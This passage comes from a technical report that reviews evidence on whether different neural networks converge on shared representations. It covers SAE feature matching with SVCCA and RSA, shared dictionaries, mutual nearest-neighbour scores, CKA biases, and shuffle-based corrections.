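For layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, the surviving pairs had an SVCCA score of 0.70, compared with 0.009 when Lan and colleagues paired the same features at random. The corresponding RSA scores were 0.195 and 0.0004. Both differences are too large to be due to chance, but the RSA score shows that the distances between features agree only loosely across the two models.

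Random pairing is an easy baseline to beat, because it pairs a feature about months with one about emotions. A stricter baseline shuffles the pairs within a single topic. Lan and colleagues used it for groups of features, including these:

| Models and topic | Features | Matched pairs | Shuffled within topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70m and 160m, time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Pythia 70m and 160m, countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
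| Pythia 70m and 160m, emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B, countries | 21 | 0.39 | 0.17 |

The first three differences are clear, but the last is not, since shuffled pairs did at least as well 7% of the time. The shuffled scores are also higher for small groups, because linear combinations are more likely to agree by chance when there are few features. A score of 0.83 for 24 features therefore isn't directly comparable with 0.59 for 228.

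This is better evidence for a common geometry than McCann's decoder cosines, because it allows for rotation and its null is scored the same way. But it applies only to the minority of features that passed the filters, and one filter selected partners that shared a token. Features for related words may have similar arrangements simply because both models learned which words occur together.

The pairs also come from small samples of text: about 30,000 tokens for Pythia, 22,500 for Gemma and 10,000 for Llama. Lan and colleagues found that a set of pairs with an average correlation of 0.6 could have an SVCCA score of only 0.03. Chance matches between rare features might explain some of these cases. Using more tokens and requiring each feature to fire a minimum number of times would show whether these cases disappear.

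### Training one dictionary for several models

Some recent projects avoid matching by training a single dictionary on several models at once, so each feature has the same index in every model. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) maps each model's activations into a shared space and trains one SAE with 32,768 features there. The SAE left 13% to 15% of the variance unexplained in the four source models and 11% in OLMo. When the researchers fed its reconstructions back into the models, predictions kept 94% to 99% of the benefit that a separate SAE for each model provides.

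*SharedSAE* (2026) measures agreement by correlating a shared feature's activity in two models over the same text, including tokens where the feature is active in only one model. For comparison, it matches each feature in separately trained SAEs to the one it correlates with best, and several features can share a partner. It includes only features that fire at least ten times. Choosing the best partner raises the scores of the separate SAEs but not those of the shared features, so this choice can't explain any advantage the shared dictionary shows.

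Training a shared dictionary may favour features that work in every model and leave out those that belong to only one, so the proportion of common features would partly reflect how the dictionary was built. The mapping into a shared space could also make models look more alike than they are. Adding a model with random weights to the same training would provide a null comparison. If its features matched those of the trained models nearly as well as the trained models' features matched one another, the method itself would be producing much of the agreement.

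## Do models share neighbourhoods? The Platonic representation hypothesis retested

Researchers can also compare two models without matching any features. They give both models the same pictures or sentences and check whether each one has the same neighbours in both models. Rotating a model's space leaves every neighbour list unchanged, so the two models don't need to share axes. Numbers without a cited source are this report's own calculations.

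### Ten neighbours out of a thousand

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as networks become more capable, they converge on one representation, whatever kind of data they learn from. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave. They argue that pictures and text record the same world, so models trained on either should come to represent the same things as similar. They suggest three reasons for convergence: fewer representations work for a model that has to solve many tasks, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions.

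Their score is called *mutual k-nearest neighbours*. Let $N_A(i)$ be the *k* inputs closest to input *i* in model *A*, and $N_B(i)$ the same for model *B*. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

$$m(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

Despite the name, two inputs don't have to choose each other, as they do in the mutual nearest neighbours of word translation. Here is an invented example with six captioned pictures and *k* = 2, where a vision model sees the pictures and a language model reads the captions:

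| Item | Neighbours by picture | Neighbours by caption | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | dog, wolf | dog, wolf | 2 of 2 |
| Dog | wolf, cat | cat, sled | 1 of 2 |
| Wolf | dog, sled | dog, cat | 1 of 2 |
| Sled | wolf, car | dog, bus | 0 of 2 |
| Car | bus, sled | bus, sled | 2 of 2 |
| Bus | car, sled | car, cat | 1 of 2 |

The score is 7/12, or 0.58. If the captions were unrelated to the pictures, each neighbour in one list would have a 2 in 5 chance of appearing in the other, so the expected score would be 0.40. In general, the chance level is $k/(n-1)$.

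Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and *k* = 10, so the score expected by chance is 0.0098. For each pair of vision and language models, they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with vision models. The best score was only 0.16, or an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement.

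### Why bigger models score higher by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two distortions that make larger models look more alike. One comes from width and mainly affects measures that use all the distances or dot products at once. The most common of these is linear *centred kernel alignment* (CKA). Let *X* and *Y* hold the two models' vectors for the same *n* inputs, one per row, with the mean subtracted:

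$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) is high when pairs of inputs with a large dot product in one model also have a large one in the other. For two unrelated sets of *n* evenly spread random vectors in *d* dimensions, it averages about $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 inputs, the average is about 0.43 in 768 dimensions and 0.80 in 4,096.

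Distance concentration explains this. If every pair of inputs is almost equally far apart in two spaces, the spaces look identical regardless of how the inputs are labelled. Real activations have a lower effective dimension, so their chance floor is lower, but it still rises with width. When Gröger and colleagues compared vision models of the same family on a fixed set of pictures, the chance threshold for CKA correlated at 0.88 with the models' combined width.

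Neighbour overlap doesn't have this problem, because the average random overlap, $k/(n-1)$, doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, *d*. According to the paper's survey of earlier work, distance concentration inflates random overlap, but the paper's own theorem shows that the average doesn't change.

The other distortion comes from choosing the best layer pair. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, and two 80-layer models have 6,400. If the pairs were independent and their chance scores normally distributed, the best of 144 would lie about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 6,400 about 3.7. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real inflation is smaller, but the best score for deeper models is still chosen from more pairs. The effect is tiny for neighbour overlap, because its chance score has a standard deviation of only about 0.001 with these 1,024 inputs.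 Even choosing the best of 6,400 pairs would raise the chance score only from its mean of 0.0098 to about 0.013.

### Shuffling the captions

Gröger and colleagues correct both distortions with one procedure:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, as in the original analysis.
2. Shuffle the captions, so that each picture has a random caption. Use the same shuffle in every layer of the language model.
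3. Recompute all the layer pairs and again keep the highest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few hundred times.
5. Pool the real score with the shuffled ones and take the 95th percentile, τ.
6. Report $(T-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, where *T* is the real score, or 0 if *T* is below τ.

Step 3 is essential. Correcting each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum left some of the inflation in place.

They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using the same Wikipedia data. The table gives the correlation between a language model's capability and its score. *Cycle k-NN* is another neighbour measure. Each input has a list of nearest neighbours in one model, and each of those neighbours has its own list in the other model. Cycle k-NN is the share of inputs that appear in at least one of their neighbours' lists.

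| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Mutual 10-nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Cycle 10-nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Unbiased CKA already accounts for width, so its score probably fell mostly because choosing layers had inflated it. Gröger and colleagues use these results to propose an *Aristotelian* hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are near each other but not on the whole arrangement. The pattern was the same for video and text.

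The correction is sound, and I would want it in any comparison that searches over layers. But the result weakens Huh and colleagues' case less than the new name suggests. They chose neighbour overlap because they had found only a very weak trend with CKA, so their main evidence survives. The global measures no longer show a trend, but all 204 pairs still score significantly above chance on them. The correction could hardly have changed the neighbour score, because with a threshold near 0.014, a raw score of 0.16 becomes about 0.15. Since the score survives, width and layer choice don't explain it, but other explanations remain possible.

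### Scale or distance?

Unlike neighbour overlap, CKA covers the whole space and uses the sizes of distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) separated these two differences by testing a global measure that ignores the sizes of distances. The measure uses each model's *minimum spanning tree*, which joins all 1,024 inputs with 1,023 links of the smallest possible total length. The score is the share of links that appear in both models' trees. The study kept the same shuffling procedure and the same 204 pairs.

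Tree overlap was significant for every pair and, like neighbour overlap, generally rose with model size. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the pairs. You et al. conclude that agreement extends beyond local neighbourhoods, and that the important contrast is between relations and distances.

The tree captures less global structure than this implies. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its single nearest neighbour. These make up at least half of the links in any tree, and about three quarters for random points in high dimensions. Much of the correlation of 0.968 therefore follows from how the tree is constructed. Comparing only the remaining links would test global structure better.

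Their test of distances is more informative. They gave each shared link partial credit according to how well the two models agreed on its length, after putting both models' distances on a common scale:

$$w = \exp\!\left(-\frac{|\ln(\text{ratio of the two distances})|}{\tau}\right)$$

This τ sets the strictness of the test and is unrelated to the threshold above. At τ = 0.1, distances that differ by 10% receive a credit of 0.39. Neighbour overlap was 86% of its original value at τ = 1, 39% at 0.1 and 6% at 0.01, and tree overlap fell by almost the same proportions. The trend with model size also flattened as the test became stricter.

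The score has to fall here, as the paper points out. All three percentages are roughly what we would see if the two distances differed by a little under 20% on average, with small differences more common than large ones. That is reasonable agreement, although distance concentration makes it easier to reach. The flattening trend is better evidence that larger models don't converge on distances.

Gröger and colleagues had reached the same conclusion from a weaker test, a version of CKA that counts only very close inputs. Its raw scores were near 1 and fell to about 0 after correction. If the vectors have length 1, as in Huh and colleagues' protocol, the test's setting was so narrow that even nearest neighbours count as unrelated. Each input then resembles only itself in both models, so the score is near 1 with any labels and the test couldn't have detected agreement on distances.

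### Agreement on broad categories

In a collection of 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbours make up about 1% of the collection. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the same 1,024 queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. With DINOv2 as the vision model and OpenLLaMA as the language model, the score for *k* = 10 fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the collection grew to 15 million. Scores between two vision models or two language models fell far less, so the size of the collection alone doesn't explain the drop. When they kept *k* at 1% of the collection as it grew, the score between vision and language models stayed stable.

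The 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the chance level. (The paper's figure of 800 fits a collection of one million.) Koepke and colleagues reply that two identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so a score far above chance isn't evidence of convergence. I think they are right, and two models can score even 0.16 by agreeing only on broad categories. Suppose both sort 1,024 inputs into the same 16 equal categories and pick each input's ten neighbours at random from the other 63 in its category. The two lists of neighbours would share 10/63 of their members on average, which is 0.16.

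If the models shared only sixteen categories, the score would also be stable when *k* stays at 1% of the collection. But with ten neighbours among 15 million pictures, the score would be only about 0.00001, so the models must share some finer structure as well. Part of that finer structure is trivial, because most of the matches that survived in the large collections were near-duplicate pictures that the researchers had failed to remove.

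*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) supports the same reading, as it found much stronger agreement between the centres of clusters than between points inside a cluster. One of Koepke and colleagues' own results fits less well. They correlated two models' distances between inputs from ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures. Over the whole collection, agreement between vision and language models was 51–58% of the level between two vision models. Within single classes, where they expected the largest gap, it was 77–85%.

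They also tested the trend on newer language models. On four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the line fitted to Huh and colleagues' models predicted the newer models' agreement with DINOv2 less accurately than guessing the average agreement would have. On two measures closer to plain text prediction, the trend partly continued.

These results make absolute scores hard to compare between studies. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026), shorter captions lowered the score and a larger *k* raised it, but the ranking of the kinds of model pair stayed almost the same. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) rescales the score so that chance is 0. This removes the direct effect of *k* and *n* on the chance level, but they still affect how fine-grained the comparison is.

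### What shared hubs could add

Hubs could also raise neighbour overlap. Gröger and colleagues don't test for this, and neither do the main experiments by You and colleagues, so the analysis that follows is this report's own. Hubs are a realistic concern because earlier studies, cited by Nielsen and colleagues, found them in text embeddings and in retrieval between text and images.

Shuffling the captions leaves the hubs in the language model's space unchanged but pairs them with random images, so they no longer line up with the vision model's hubs. If the same items were hubs in both models, that overlap would raise the real score but not the shuffled scores.

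Suppose 20 of the 1,024 items are hubs in both models, and every list of ten contains four of these hubs, picked at random, and six other random items. The models agree only on which items are hubs. Two lists then share 4 × 4/20 = 0.8 hubs on average and almost nothing else, so the score is about 0.084. The shuffled scores still average 0.0098 and almost never exceed 0.02, so the agreement would count as highly significant under this procedure.

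This agreement is real, because it depends on the true pairing of pictures and captions. For example, a plain view of a town with the caption "View of the town" might be close to many other items in both models. But the agreement is only about how typical each item is, which is a single number per item. Shared meaning would require the same particular items to be close to each other in both models.

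The size of the effect depends on how uneven the neighbour counts are. If lists depend only on each item's popularity, the expected score is about

$$\frac{k}{n}\,\bigl(1+\rho\,c_A c_B\bigr)$$

where $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the standard deviations of the two models' neighbour counts divided by their mean, and ρ is the correlation between the counts. Shuffling makes ρ zero on average. To reach 0.16 this way, both models would need identical hubs and counts with a standard deviation of about 39 around a mean of 10. Hubs as strong as those that Salvy and colleagues measured in image and music data would give only about 0.02 to 0.03, even if both models shared them all. Shared hubs are therefore unlikely to explain the best scores, but they could account for much of a low one.

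Cycle k-NN offers some indirect evidence that shared hubs alone don't explain why neighbour overlap rises with capability. A hub can appear in hundreds of neighbour lists, but its own list has only ten places, so it can include few of the items that list it. In the example with 20 hubs, the cycle score would be about 0.07 both before and after shuffling, so shared hubs alone would not raise the corrected score. Gröger and colleagues found that the corrected score rises with capability as strongly as neighbour overlap does.

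Mutual proximity would test this directly. Researchers would apply it within each model's space, then build the neighbour lists and repeat the shuffling. It suits this case better than CSLS, which was designed for matching two sets. In the 20-hub example, the score should fall to about chance. If the real scores stayed near 0.16, the agreement would be about particular items.

A useful second check would be a stricter shuffle that exchanges captions only between items with similar neighbour counts in the language model. This would keep hubs paired with hubs, so shared hubs would raise the shuffled scores as much as the real score. Gröger and colleagues already recommend shuffling within groups when the samples are clustered. Two models that share only 16 broad categories would still pass both checks.
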